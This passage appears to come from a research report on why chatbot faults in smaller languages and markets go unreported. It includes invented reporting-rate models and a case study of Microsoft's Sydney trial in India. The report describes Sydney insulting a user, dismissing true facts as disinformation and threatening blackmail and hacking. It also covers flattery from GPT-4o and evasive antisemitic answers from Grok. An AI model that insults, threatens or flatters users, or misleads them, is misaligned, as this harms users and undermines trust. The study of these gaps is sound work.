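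Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of its quality. The difference may be appropriate if only the tone varies and both learn that the plan has no realistic source of customers, but if only the Russian speaker learns this, the Hindi speaker has received worse advice. Similarly, a warning about mixing two medicines can be more or less formal in Arabic than in English, but it should appear in both. The published averages do not show how often important corrections or warnings were missing.

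Some of ADL's findings show clear failures, while others are open to debate. A Persian speaker who asks about an ongoing war and gets a hypothetical answer is clearly worse off. Gemini's treatment of a word that ADL translates as "Jewlike" is harder to judge. In English, Gemini called it an antisemitic trope. In Persian, where the word is a common derogatory adjective, it mostly discussed national interests and strategy instead. ADL thinks the model should name the prejudice in both languages, but accepts that reasonable people will disagree about where a cultural norm ends and a harmful idea begins. Persian speakers arguably don't need to be told that the word is an insult, but this defense doesn't apply to Grok's Persian answers about whether Donald Trump was a "puppet" of the Jews. Some of those answers said only that he was not a puppet in a strict or simple sense, whereas the English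 answers rejected the claim outright.

Adaptation can also serve a government more than the user. PBS (2026) carried an Associated Press report on a study by Meta's Oversight Board, in which Claude agreed to write a pamphlet criticising Donald Trump or King Charles III, but declined to write one about Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader. This suggests a difference by country, not necessarily by language, so a Thai user writing in English could get the same refusal.

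### Answers that users cannot check

Many people use a chatbot because they can't read or write a language they need. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found that about 39% of the Australian conversations it examined were in languages other than English, and that translation was the most common kind of writing task. A user who needs help with a formal English letter may be unable to tell whether the letter is right.

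The health errors that have received the most attention come from translation software. Rest of World, a news outlet that covers technology outside the West, reported several in Tigrinya, a language with about 9 million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. *AI companies are at risk of making Silicon Valley's harmful mistakes* quotes a passage describing how machine translation turned smallpox into syphilis, gonorrhoea into diabetes, and intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides. Digital Trends retold the story alongside warnings about chatbots that misunderstand people's languages, so readers could think a chatbot had made these errors.

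Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues found the same errors in Google Translate (*Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages*, 2025). They used it to translate 500 English sentences into Tigrinya and 500 into Amharic, the most widely used language of Ethiopia. Half came from World Health Organization documents and half from discharge notes at a hospital in Boston. Native speakers rated whether each translation kept its meaning and how much clinical risk it carried, and a physician who speaks both languages checked the ratings.

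Across the two languages, 46.6% of the translated discharge sentences failed to convey the original meaning, as did 38.5% of the general health sentences. These rates are probably higher than a typical patient would encounter, because Nigatu and colleagues wanted a wide range of errors and deliberately included sentences that changed greatly when Google Translate translated them into the target language and back into English. They also selected sentences by the number of medical terms. Still, some errors were systematic. Google Translate consistently translated "antibiotics" as "insecticide" in Tigrinya. Neither rewording the English first nor translating through Arabic fixed this error.

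Patients are more likely to notice some translation errors than others. Someone who reads that a hospital has given them insecticide through a drip will probably suspect a mistake. But in another sentence, an instruction to put no weight on a limb became an instruction to put weight on it. In a third, the weight threshold for calling a doctor changed from 5 pounds to 5 kilograms, more than twice as much. Both mistranslations sound sensible to a patient who can't read the English, and a doctor who reads only English can't spot the errors either.

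The study did not test a chatbot, so its rates can't be applied to chatbots. It cites earlier research in which ChatGPT and Google Translate were about equally good at translating discharge instructions into Spanish and Portuguese, and both did much worse in lower-resource languages such as Haitian Creole. Chatbots have improved since then, but probably not evenly across languages.

People who notice a translation error may blame the person who relied on the translation. Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation* describes asylum seekers who use machine translation for the many documents in an application, and says that officials often reject their applications over "inconsistencies" that the software introduced. The organisation provides human translators and gives no figure for how often this happens. If its account is right, these officials are finding translation errors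 but recording them as faults in the applicants' stories.

A chatbot can also give advice that is correct for a country where the user doesn't live. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) examined how models use the language of a question as a clue to where the user lives. Someone in Texas who asks in Vietnamese about unpaid wages could, for example, get an accurate account of Vietnamese labour law. The answer would read well, and users who know the least about American institutions would be the most likely to be misled. The study identifies this as a plausible risk but did not measure harm to users.

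### Faults that show only in comparison

People who use only one language can notice some of these faults. An answer may contradict something they know, as when a chatbot denies a war they have seen on the news, or it may be absurd, like the insecticide. Many of the other faults look normal to them. A Twi speaker who gets an answer without sources may assume that the product never gives any, and a Hindi speaker whose business plan gets warm praise has no reason to complain. GPT-4o's flattery became obvious in 2025 because users could compare it with the same product a week earlier. They could not make that comparison if the flattery had always been stronger in their language.

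Even a bilingual user who asks the same question in both languages learns little from comparing the answers. Search Engine Journal, a trade publication for marketers, asked Claude Sonnet 5 shopping and travel questions in five languages, 40 times each, with web search turned off. For a return flight from London to Tenerife, Claude recommended British Airways in 52.5% of the Persian replies and none of the Russian ones, 72.5% of which recommended easyJet. Neither recommendation is obviously wrong, and in four of the six categories the same brand came first in every language.

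Claude's choice of airline also varied between replies in the same language. Going by the published shares, two people who both asked in English would get different airlines about 66% of the time, compared with about 83% if one asked in Persian and the other in Russian. Someone who asks once in each of two languages and gets different airlines therefore can't tell whether the language caused the difference.

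Small differences in tone are even harder to detect. Suppose the average warmth of replies in two languages differs by a fifth of a standard deviation, which is about the size of the larger shifts that Anthropic reports for individual models. If warmth follows a bell curve, a random reply in the warmer language would be warmer than a random reply in the other language only 56% of the time. A researcher would need almost 400 conversations in each language for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Anthropic can make this comparison with its own records, but a user can't.

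When users can see a fault only by comparing answers in two languages, the reporting probability, q, is lower even before counting complaints that never reach the developer. Suppose, with invented figures, that a user asks the same question in a second language in one conversation out of a thousand, and that 2% of those who see a fault this way report it. Then q is 0.002%, a thousand times lower than if every affected user could see the fault. In a language with 20,000 conversations a day, a fault in one answer out of three would produce about one report a week, and a fault in 10 conversations per million would produce one in almost 700 years. At these rates, comparison by users could reveal only very common faults in a small language.

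Bilingual users are best able to compare a chatbot's answers in English and another language, but they may have little reason to ask in the other language. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) found that people rarely wrote to a chatbot in languages where models scored below about 65% on a test of knowledge and reasoning. Even Arabic appeared less than a hundredth as often as English. Some speakers of these languages probably did not use the chatbot at all, while others wrote in English.

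Switching to English does not remove the disadvantage. In *Lost in Translation* (unrelated to ADL's report of the same name), Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) rewrote real requests for writing help at different levels of English fluency and gave them to 34 downloadable models. The models' answers echoed weaker vocabulary and organisation, though not spelling mistakes, and the least fluent requests got noticeably worse answers than the most fluent ones. A Yoruba speaker who writes in hesitant English may therefore get a poorer answer than a fluent speaker, and the exchange would be recorded as English in a count of conversations by language.

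## From an event to a recognised report

The reporting probability, q, puts into one number everything that can go wrong between a fault in a conversation and a report that somebody can act on. Breaking it into steps makes it easier to see where language and location could matter. Mengesha and colleagues list six steps that an event has to pass before it appears in a public incident database:

- Detection: the harm happens in a way that somebody could notice.
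- Attribution: somebody identifies an AI system as the cause.
- Recording: somebody keeps evidence of what happened.
- Disclosure and reporting: a person who has seen that evidence makes it known.
- Capture: the database's contributors or software find the report.
- Scope: the event counts as an incident under the database's rules.

They count geography and language among the biases that affect these steps. They give two hypothetical extremes, an American chatbot whose shocking reply goes viral and a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes without any journalist noticing. Most of the evidence on individual steps comes from other sources, and much of it concerns speech recognition, social media or medicine rather than chatbots.

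A report doesn't always need to pass all six steps. A developer can act on a complaint after the fourth, while the last two, capture and scope, matter to people who rely on the public record.

### Noticing a fault and blaming the model

Some faults show only when a user compares answers in two languages, and others are in text the user can't read. A confident tone can also hide an error. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) gave three models 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages and had the models express how certain they were. When GPT-4o expressed high certainty, its answer was wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% of the time in Mandarin. The error rates in French, German and Japanese were also higher than in English.

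Rathi and colleagues then showed bilingual people the opening words of answers to hard trivia questions, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. Reliance was high in every language. Participants were more likely to disregard a hedge such as "I think" in Japanese than in English, which cancelled out the benefit of the models hedging more often in Japanese. Someone who relies on an answer without checking it will usually miss the error, so these results suggest that detection is weaker outside English. The evidence is indirect because the experiment measured reliance, not how many errors people noticed, and all five languages tested have plenty of digital text.

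Some weaknesses in detection may be similar everywhere. CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, based on interviews with chatbot users in the United States and India, found that interviewees largely assumed an answer reflected the sources it linked to.

Developers also run automated checks on conversations, but these miss many problems. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. If the checks work less well in Amharic than in English, users have to detect more of the problems in Amharic themselves. Such a difference in the checks is plausible because English-centred filters lose accuracy on requests adapted to African languages, but the cloud study does not establish it.

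A user who notices a bad result may still blame the wrong cause. Liang and Wassink (2026), in *This Wasn't Made for Me*, surveyed 215 speakers of under-represented varieties of English in four parts of the United States about speech-to-text software. Participants recognised that the developers had not designed it for people like them, yet they often saw its failures as a sign of their own inadequacy. Similarly, a Yoruba speaker who gets a muddled answer from a chatbot might conclude that the question was badly phrased.

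There is similar evidence from India. For *Because AI is 100% right and safe*, Kapania, Siy and colleagues (2022) interviewed 32 people and surveyed 459, of whom 79.2% accepted decisions made by AI. Users tended to forgive the systems' errors or blame themselves. This could reduce complaints about chatbots in India, but the study predates ChatGPT. It also covered only one country, so it can't show that Indians blame themselves more than Americans do, and Liang and Wassink found plenty of self-blame among Americans.

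Formal complaints require more than a suspicion that a chatbot was at fault. ThePrint, an Indian news site, describes a paper arguing that the definitions in India's consumer protection law are wide enough to cover a chatbot that encourages self-harm. A central difficulty is proving that the chatbot caused the harm. People in larger markets face this too, though they may find it easier to get a lawyer or an expert who knows how chatbots work.

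### Keeping a record and finding someone to tell

Developers need enough detail to reproduce a fault. OpenAI's *How can I contact support?* asks users for the steps that led to the problem, the time it occurred and any screenshots. Support staff may also request a HAR file, a log of the traffic between a browser and a website. Anthropic tells people who report harmful output to email enough detail for the company to replicate it. Replicating a chatbot's output is difficult because the same question can produce a different answer each time.

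Language plausibly affects this step, but the effect is poorly documented. A screenshot in Tigrinya takes more work to translate and search than copied text, and a user with little English may struggle with English instructions for making a HAR file. A similar problem may arise in clinical trials. *Translation and interpreting services must be considered across the lifecycle* (2026) warns that patients with limited English may be unable to use English-only symptom diaries, and it also warns of under-reporting and delays in recognising serious side effects.

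The clearest documented example of a language barrier to reporting comes from Facebook. KVIA, an American television station, quotes an internal research note from January 2021 about the options for reporting hate speech in Afghanistan. Facebook had translated only a few of these options into Pashto, and most of the sub-categories were still in English. The Pashto translation of "hate speech" seemed inaccurate, and the Dari instructions had similar problems. MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021) adds that Facebook did not translate its pages on hate speech and misinformation into either language. A Pashto speaker could therefore recognise a harmful post and still not find the right way to report it. This evidence does not show how many complaints the barrier stopped.

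AI developers appear to offer more than Facebook did in Afghanistan. OpenAI provides support in "most languages" and continues in English when it doesn't support the user's own. Its AI phone service can't accept reports of safety problems, so callers have to use the reporting tool in the app or a web form. In June 2025, Anthropic's help centre was available in 11 languages, which did not include Hindi, Arabic or Dutch, though all three were among the 20 most common languages on the Claude website a year later. A Hindi speaker could still email a complaint in Hindi, but the company would decide whether to run it through a translator.

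People can press ChatGPT's thumbs-down button without knowing English, but the click alone does not explain what was wrong. In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) note that users everywhere get the same feedback buttons. They also argue that the design encourages quick, individual judgments and discourages discussion that could help users discover that others had seen the same fault. Their survey can't show whether feedback differs by language, since the participants recruited through the survey platform Prolific had to be fluent in English.

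Users may care about a fault even when few of them complain. Most of Liang and Wassink's participants had to keep adjusting how they spoke to make the software work, yet they were very willing to help improve it. Other users leave. Liang and Wassink cite research in which about 76% of people who found the effort and concerns excessive said they would never return to voice assistants. When users leave a chatbot, the developer loses their complaints and the future conversations in which the fault would have recurred.

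Language barriers often come with a shortage of staff. In *Factors influencing adverse events reporting within the health care system*, health workers in northern Ghana explained why they received few reports of side effects from malaria drugs. They said that nobody routinely told patients to report side effects and that there were too few qualified staff to do so. One worker also recalled a language barrier that prevented communication with patients. Because these problems occurred together, one can't tell how many reports were lost to language alone, and the same would be true of a chatbot company with no local office.

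Where people live can also affect how they report problems, even if they speak the same language. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users formal ways to report illegal content and challenge some moderation decisions, so a Portuguese speaker in Lisbon has rights that one in Maputo lacks. OpenAI publishes data on these reports and complaints alongside its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*. The gap will probably grow, because the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "Very Large Online Search Engine" on 31 August 2026, which brings stricter rules. OpenAI has to comply with them by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. But these procedures mainly cover illegal content and breaches of OpenAI's terms, so they may not help much with problems such as a chatbot that is too flattering.

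Reporting systems can be poor even in a large, well-regulated market. *ChatGPT's reporting system fails to protect child users, advocacy group warns* (Brandstätter, 2025) describes field research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which concluded that ChatGPT fell short of baseline expectations for reporting. Some losses at this step therefore probably affect users everywhere.

### Getting into a database

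The AI Incident Database relies on people to send it material. Mengesha and colleagues count 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read, although some run searches and use Google Translate to cover sources in other languages. Whether a story in Amharic gets into the database may therefore depend on the reading and search habits of a few people.

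The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor that uses language models to identify incidents in groups of related news articles from a news intelligence platform. Automation could make it easier to cover many languages, but the monitor can only identify an event if the platform collects press coverage of it. Local newspapers therefore matter to both databases, though less to the AI Incident Database, which also takes social media posts and legal filings. Mengesha and colleagues say that such databases over-represent dramatic events reported in English, so a language effect is better supported at this step than at most others.

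Language should matter least at the final step, because the definitions of an incident apply equally to Tamil and English conversations. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harm and near harm, while the OECD's monitor has a separate category, hazards, for events that could plausibly lead to harm. The European Union's AI Act has a much narrower category of "serious incident", which includes deaths, serious harm to health and serious damage to property. However, a chatbot that leaves out its sources in Twi or doesn't correct a mistake in Hindi may never cause an event that anyone would file as an incident. If faults outside English are more often of this kind, the definitions could exclude more of them even though their wording is unbiased.

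### How the losses multiply

An event has to pass every step to become a recognised report, so its overall chance is the product of the chances at each step. The table compares 100,000 occurrences of a problem in a large English-speaking market with the same number in a small language. All the figures are invented. For the small language, the chance of passing each of the first five steps is half as high.

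| Step | Chance of passing, large market | Occurrences left | Chance of passing, small language | Occurrences left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.5 | 50,000 | 0.25 | 25,000 |
| Attribution | 0.5 | 25,000 | 0.25 | 6,250 |
| Recording | 0.4 | 10,000 | 0.2 | 1,250 |
| Disclosure and reporting | 0.2 | 2,000 | 0.1 | 125 |
| Capture | 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.25 | about 31 |
| Scope | 0.8 | 800 | 0.8 | 25 |

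This gives a q of 0.008 for the large market and 0.00025 for the small language. Halving the chance at each of five steps makes the overall chance 32 times lower. Fixing a single step, for example by translating the complaint form, would only double the small language's q to 0.0005.

A developer that reads complaints directly needs only the first four steps. Its chance of hearing about an occurrence is 0.02 in the large market and 0.00125 in the small language, a 16-fold difference. Both values of q are high compared with the self-harm estimates for 2025, which imply about three database entries for every million conversations with a bad reply. If the true chances are lower by the same factor in both groups, the ratio between them stays the same.

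Multiplying the figures is valid only if each one is the chance that an event passes a step given that it has passed the earlier ones. People who notice a fault may be unusually good at identifying its cause and reporting it, in which case multiplying population averages would make q too low.

A few well-connected users can also make a large difference. Suppose that 5% of the small language's users are bilingual and have the large market's q of 0.008, while the other 95% have 0.00025. The average q rises to about 0.00064, and the bilingual 5% produce 63% of the reports. The developer would then hear mostly about faults that bilingual users encounter, which may differ from those that affect everyone else.

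### The wait for a first report

Each conversation leads to a report with probability r × q. If conversations are independent, the first report comes after an average of 1/(r × q) conversations, just as it takes an average of six throws to get a six with a die. With N now standing for the number of conversations per day, the mean wait therefore equals the average gap between reports:

mean wait in days = 1 / (N × r × q)

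| Group of users | Conversations per day (N) | Occurrence rate (r) | Reporting probability (q) | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large market | 10 million | 1 in a million | 0.008 | 12.5 days |
| Small language, equally good reporting | 100,000 | 1 in a million | 0.008 | 1,250 days |
| Small language, weaker reporting | 100,000 | 1 in a million | 0.00025 | 40,000 days |
| Small language, weaker reporting and a more frequent problem | 100,000 | 10 in a million | 0.00025 | 4,000 days |

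In this example, having fewer conversations makes the wait 100 times longer, and weaker reporting makes it another 32 times longer. Even if reporting worked equally well in both markets, users of the small language would wait more than three years for the first report. If the problem were ten times as frequent among them as in the large market, the wait with weaker reporting would still be about 11 years.

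Mean waits of 4,000 and 40,000 days are about 11 and 110 years, longer than any chatbot model is likely to stay in service. The chance of at least one report within t days is therefore a more useful measure. It equals 1 − e^(−t/W), where W is the mean wait in days. Over one year, a report from the large market is practically certain, but the chance is about 9% when the mean wait is 4,000 days and 0.9% when it is 40,000. In the small language, the developer will most likely replace the model before anyone reports the problem.

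On average, 1/q conversations are affected up to and including the first one reported, which is 125 in the large market and 4,000 in the small language. Having fewer users lengthens the wait for that report but doesn't change the number of affected conversations, while weaker reporting increases both.

The formula assumes that conversations are independent, that the rates stay constant, and that one report is enough. A widely shared screenshot breaks the first assumption. People who see it know what the fault looks like and that the model caused it, so they are more likely to notice and report the same fault. Discovery could then take days instead of years. But a screenshot in Pashto will mostly affect people who read Pashto, unless somebody translates it.

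The rates can also change suddenly, for example when an update introduces a fault or a product gains many new users. One report is often not enough for a developer to recognise a problem, as with the early complaints about Anthropic's routing error. If the developer needs ten reports, every mean wait in the table becomes ten times as long.

### Problems in every language and problems in one

If a problem occurs in several groups of users, the mean wait for the first report is one divided by the groups' combined number of reports per day. When the problem occurs at the same rate in both groups, the large market produces 0.08 reports a day and the small language with weaker reporting produces 0.000025. The mean wait for the two together is 12.5 days, almost the same as for the large market alone. The problem would have to be 3,200 times as frequent in the small language as in the large market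 for both groups to be equally likely to report it first.

Users in the large market won't encounter a problem that occurs only in the small language, so the waits of 4,000 or 40,000 days apply. Google Translate's "insecticide" error in Tigrinya is a real example, because complaints from people translating into Spanish won't reveal it, however many people do so. The request-specific gaps in the refusal tests suggest that chatbots have such faults too.

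A shared problem can also take longer to find if a company releases the product first in a small market. Suppose a trial there lasts 90 days, with 100,000 conversations a day, and the problem occurs once in a million conversations. The chance of a report during the trial is about 7% with the higher q and 0.2% with the lower one. If the company then releases the product in the large market, the first report arrives on average 12.5 days later, more than 100 days after the trial began.

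A trial is much better at finding common faults. A problem that occurs in one in a thousand conversations would produce its first report after an average of 1.25 days with the higher q and 40 days with the lower one. The developer still has to recognise what the report means, which makes the Microsoft support thread about an early Bing chatbot in India relevant.

A problem that occurs in all languages can persist in some of them after developers fix it in others. If they correct it with more training on English examples, the correction may carry over poorly to other languages, as safety training sometimes does. Complaints in English would stop, and the problem would remain only in languages with few reports. Restoring an earlier version of the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in 2025, avoids this because it removes the faulty version for everyone.

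## Regional deployments: what users reported and who noticed

Microsoft's trial of its Bing chatbot in India is the best-documented case of a regional report that a developer missed. A user complained on the company's support forum in November 2022, but the complaint attracted almost no attention until February 2023, after users of the public version had encountered the same behaviour. Faults in other chatbots became public much faster in South Korea and Turkey, and Indonesia and Malaysia acted quickly over another fault. Those cases differ from the Indian one in several ways besides location.

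### The complaint of November 2022

The chatbot's internal code name was Sydney. On 23 November 2022, a user posting as Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's forum that "Sidney" was misbehaving. Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, reports that the chatbot turned rude after Gupta compared it to a robot named Sophia. Gupta warned that Microsoft would hear about this, and the chatbot answered that nobody would listen, adding, "You are irrelevant and doomed. You are wasting your time and energy." When Gupta mentioned sharing screenshots, it called the user delusional or paranoid.

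These replies were insults rather than threats. Explicit threats appeared in February 2023, when the public version told the philosophy professor Seth Lazar that it could blackmail and hack him.

The thread also contained other complaints. Al-Sibai's *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago* describes an exchange dated 5 December in which the chatbot insisted that Parag Agrawal still ran Twitter. When the user replied that Elon Musk now owned it, the chatbot accused the user of spreading disinformation. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird*, the user offered one of Musk's tweets as proof, and the chatbot called it a hoax. A second person, who had used the chatbot from mid-December to early January, reported similar replies. The Decoder does not say when this person posted, so the second complaint may have come much later than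 the first.

Gupta's post named the product, quoted the chatbot's replies and appeared on the company's own forum, but the support agent who answered did not recognise the chatbot. Matsakis (2023), in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*, quotes her asking, "Is this regarding a Bing issue?" The complaint got through four of the six steps between an event and a recognised report, namely detection, attribution, recording and disclosure. But the agent couldn't tell what it meant, so it does not count as a report under the definition of q.

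Gupta's tone may also have made the complaint easier to dismiss. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* notes that the user swore at the chatbot and became more aggressive over time. Someone skimming the transcript could have taken it for a quarrel the user started.

No news outlet has confirmed that the quoted replies are genuine. Neither Mollman nor Al-Sibai could verify them independently, but there are good reasons to believe them. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have known about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses months ago* reports that the edit history shows no revisions since the posts' original dates. The code name became widely known only in February 2023, so an outsider would have struggled to invent the complaint eleven weeks earlier. Microsoft has also confirmed that it was testing a chatbot called Sydney in India.

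### Recognition in February 2023

Microsoft opened the new Bing to a limited group of users on 7 February 2023, 76 days after Gupta's post. Within about a week, users and journalists were publishing hostile replies from the chatbot. In the best-known conversation, it told Kevin Roose, a columnist at the *New York Times*, that it loved him and that he was not happily married. On 17 February, ten days after the public launch, Microsoft responded by limiting each conversation to five turns.

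Three days later, on Monday 20 February, Ben Schmidt, an information designer at the mapping firm Nomic, found the old thread and posted about it on the social network Mastodon. Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, linked to the thread the same day and pointed out that it predated ChatGPT's release by a week. The AI researcher Gary Marcus first suspected a hoax but wrote about the thread on Tuesday, and newspapers and technology sites followed.

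Recognition therefore has two possible dates. The public and Microsoft had recognised the behaviour by 17 February, 86 days after the first known report. The report itself was recognised on 20 February, after 89 days. The full discovery latency is unknown because nobody outside Microsoft knows when the behaviour first occurred. Gupta may have been the first person to see it or only the first to complain publicly.

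The order of events matters more than the exact number of days. A complaint from India had no effect until the same behaviour appeared in a market that American journalists were watching, and Schmidt had reason to take an interest in an old forum thread because the chatbot was already in the news. If Microsoft had fixed the fault before the public launch, or cancelled the product, the thread might still be unknown. Microsoft has since taken the forum down. Willison noted in a July 2025 update that an archived copy of this thread survives, but complaints that never became famous may be much harder to find.

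### What Microsoft knew

On 19 February, one day before Schmidt's post, Mikhail Parakhin, who was in charge of Bing as Microsoft's chief executive for advertising and web services, tweeted that Sydney "was running in several markets for a year with no one complaining". He added that there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type". When someone asked which markets, he said mostly India and Indonesia. Matsakis reports that Parakhin later acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases in its analysis.

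The first statement could have been sincere. Parakhin's team presumably analysed feedback from particular channels, which may not have included a support forum. If so, he described the team's data accurately but was wrong about what users had experienced. He also said that the team had concentrated on accuracy, security and what Microsoft calls responsible AI, so it may not have been checking whether the chatbot quarrelled with people.

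Low exposure could also explain why so few complaints appeared. In another tweet, Parakhin said that most people exchanged only one to three messages with the chatbot, and that his team had only recently learned how its behaviour drifted in long conversations. Jordi Ribas, who ran search and AI at Microsoft, wrote in a blog post on 21 February that very long sessions could confuse the model and produce a tone the company did not intend.

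If the fault occurs only in long conversations, only those should count as exposure. Suppose Indian users held a million conversations during the trial and 1% were long enough for the fault to occur. N would then be 10,000. If the fault occurred in 1% of those, it would have affected 100 conversations, and with a reporting probability of 2%, Microsoft could expect two complaints. These invented figures show that a year with very few complaints is possible even if users are willing to complain, though that does not excuse the loss of the complaint that did arrive.

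Microsoft's official statements do not fit easily with Parakhin's. A spokesperson said that the company began testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020, and that lessons from those tests helped shape the new Bing. The version sent to Digital Trends left out India and said only that testing began "more than a year ago". These dates are compatible with each other and with Parakhin's "a year" if Microsoft tested several versions one after another, and Parakhin did describe the development as gradual. It is harder to explain how the company learned from its Indian users but heard nothing from them about the fault that later caused it the most trouble.

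Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told the columnist Roose after his exchange with Sydney that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". This is a reasonable argument for testing with real users, but Microsoft had already run such a test, and one of the users had found the fault.

### How much of the delay was due to India

The quoted exchanges, the complaint and the agent's reply were all in English, so any engineer at Microsoft's headquarters could have read them without a translator. The Bing case is therefore evidence of a market gap, but it is little evidence of what would have happened to a complaint in Hindi or Tamil.

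Even the market gap is hard to isolate, because the two deployments differed in more than country. Microsoft did not initially disclose the Indian trial, as Matsakis points out, which would help explain why a support agent had never heard of the product. Technology journalists around the world attended or followed the public launch. It also came more than two months after the release of ChatGPT, which had made chatbots one of the biggest stories in the news. In November 2022, few people would have known what to make of a search engine that called its user irrelevant. The number of users probably differed too, and the model may have as well.

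An American in an equally little-publicized trial might have written to the same forum and received the same baffled answer. English-speaking programmers waited weeks for Anthropic to trace the faults in Claude, even though they were complaining about a well-known product. The fairest comparison would pair two little-publicized trials of the same chatbot in the same month, one in India and one in the United States, but there is no public record of such a pair.

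Still, the tests' low profile was connected to their location. Microsoft tested early versions mostly in India and Indonesia, then presented the finished product in the United States. If companies tend to run quiet trials in countries where the press is less likely to notice, users there will see faults first and have the least chance of making them known. This gap between markets would exist even if support staff treated every complaint equally.

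There may also be a gap in the reporting from Indonesia. None of the 2023 accounts cited here quotes an Indonesian user, although Parakhin and Schmidt both named the country. The chatbot may have had fewer users there or behaved better. People may also have complained in Indonesian, in posts that none of the English-speaking journalists covering the story searched for. The public evidence isn't enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

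### The reported test of GPT-4

In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo made a more serious claim about the Indian trial in a *New York Times* article about OpenAI employees who thought the company was reckless (Roose, 2024). Kokotajlo had worked on governance at OpenAI and had left that April. He said that in 2022 Microsoft began testing a version of Bing in India that some OpenAI employees believed contained GPT-4, which was then unreleased. He also said colleagues had told him that Microsoft ran the test without approval from the two companies' joint deployment safety board, which was supposed to review new models for major risks before release.

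Microsoft at first denied this. Its spokesman Frank Shaw said the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He added that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had approved it. The NZ Herald carried the first version of the article, which contains only the denial.

After publication, Microsoft reversed its position, and the *New York Times* updated its article. Shaw said that Bing had run "a small flight that mixed in results from an early version" of the model that became GPT-4. A flight is a limited trial in which some users receive an experimental version. Shaw also confirmed that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand, though it approved them later. Microsoft's admission is the strongest evidence that the test took place, since the company had good reason to stand by its denial if it could.

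Later accounts add details, but one introduces an error. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, says that OpenAI's chief executive did not tell the company's board about the unapproved test. In April 2026, the *New Yorker* published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, a summary of the investigation by the Indian news outlet Madhyamam, says that OpenAI had advised against the test and that a director, Tasha McCauley, learned of it informally after a board meeting. Madhyamam also writes that Microsoft confirmed the test only after the *New Yorker* article, but the updated *New York Times* text had included the confirmation almost two years earlier.

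These accounts are not fully independent. Jacob Hilton, a researcher quoted in Madhyamam as saying that the incident was "completely ignored", signed the same open letter as Kokotajlo in 2024, and the directors who came to distrust Altman had their own reasons to raise the matter. Microsoft confirmed the use of an early GPT-4 and the missing review, but not the claim that OpenAI advised against the test.

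Microsoft has stated in a policy document that it and OpenAI established the joint board's processes in 2021 and applied them to GPT-4. A process for reviewing models before release was therefore available when the Indian test began, although Shaw's mention of a "predecessor" might suggest that it did not yet exist in 2022.

Kokotajlo said that the safety board learned of the tests from a series of reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release. If this is right, some complaints from India reached people who could understand them. Parakhin's team may have heard nothing while members of a safety board in the same partnership knew from the reports that something was wrong.

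That would change the lesson of the case, because the company would have failed to act or communicate internally more than it failed to discover the problem. Better monitoring of Indian forums would have helped little if the people who already knew did not intend to delay the launch. A 2023 *Wall Street Journal* article gives this reading some support. It reported that OpenAI warned Microsoft early that year that the chatbot needed more training to reduce inaccurate or bizarre responses. But Kokotajlo was describing what others had told him, and he gave no dates for the reports. Microsoft has not confirmed this part of his account in its published statements.

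The quoted posts don't show which model Gupta was talking to. It could have been GPT-4, since Kokotajlo places the test in 2022 and the replies closely resemble those of the public version, which ran on a form of GPT-4. But the test was small and mixed its results with those of other models, and Microsoft had been testing Sydney on earlier models for about two years. The resemblance could also come from instructions or training that several versions shared.

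Gupta's complaint would have been worth knowing about before the launch, whichever model Sydney was running on. It was an early report of the fault that embarrassed Microsoft in February if the model was an early GPT-4, and if the model was older, it showed that Sydney could turn hostile before GPT-4 arrived.

### Lee Luda in South Korea

Unlike the Bing case, which involved a foreign developer's quiet trial, the South Korean case involved a local company's chatbot whose problems emerged in public. Scatter Lab, a start-up in Seoul, released Lee Luda on Facebook Messenger in late December 2020. The chatbot wrote Korean in the persona of a 20-year-old student and attracted about 750,000 users within three weeks. Users shared screenshots of it making hateful remarks about lesbians and disabled people. The company suspended the service around 11 January 2021.

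South Korea's data protection regulator also investigated how Scatter Lab had used people's private messages to train the chatbot, and fined the company that April. The regulator acted on privacy grounds, after users and the press had publicized the hateful replies and the company had suspended the service.

The Lee Luda case shows that a fault can surface quickly without a single complaint in English. Scatter Lab's staff read Korean, South Korea was the product's only market, and users could take their screenshots to Korean journalists, who could read them. The case does not show that a Korean complaint would be as quick to reach a developer in California, for whom South Korea is a small market.

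### Grok's insults in Turkish

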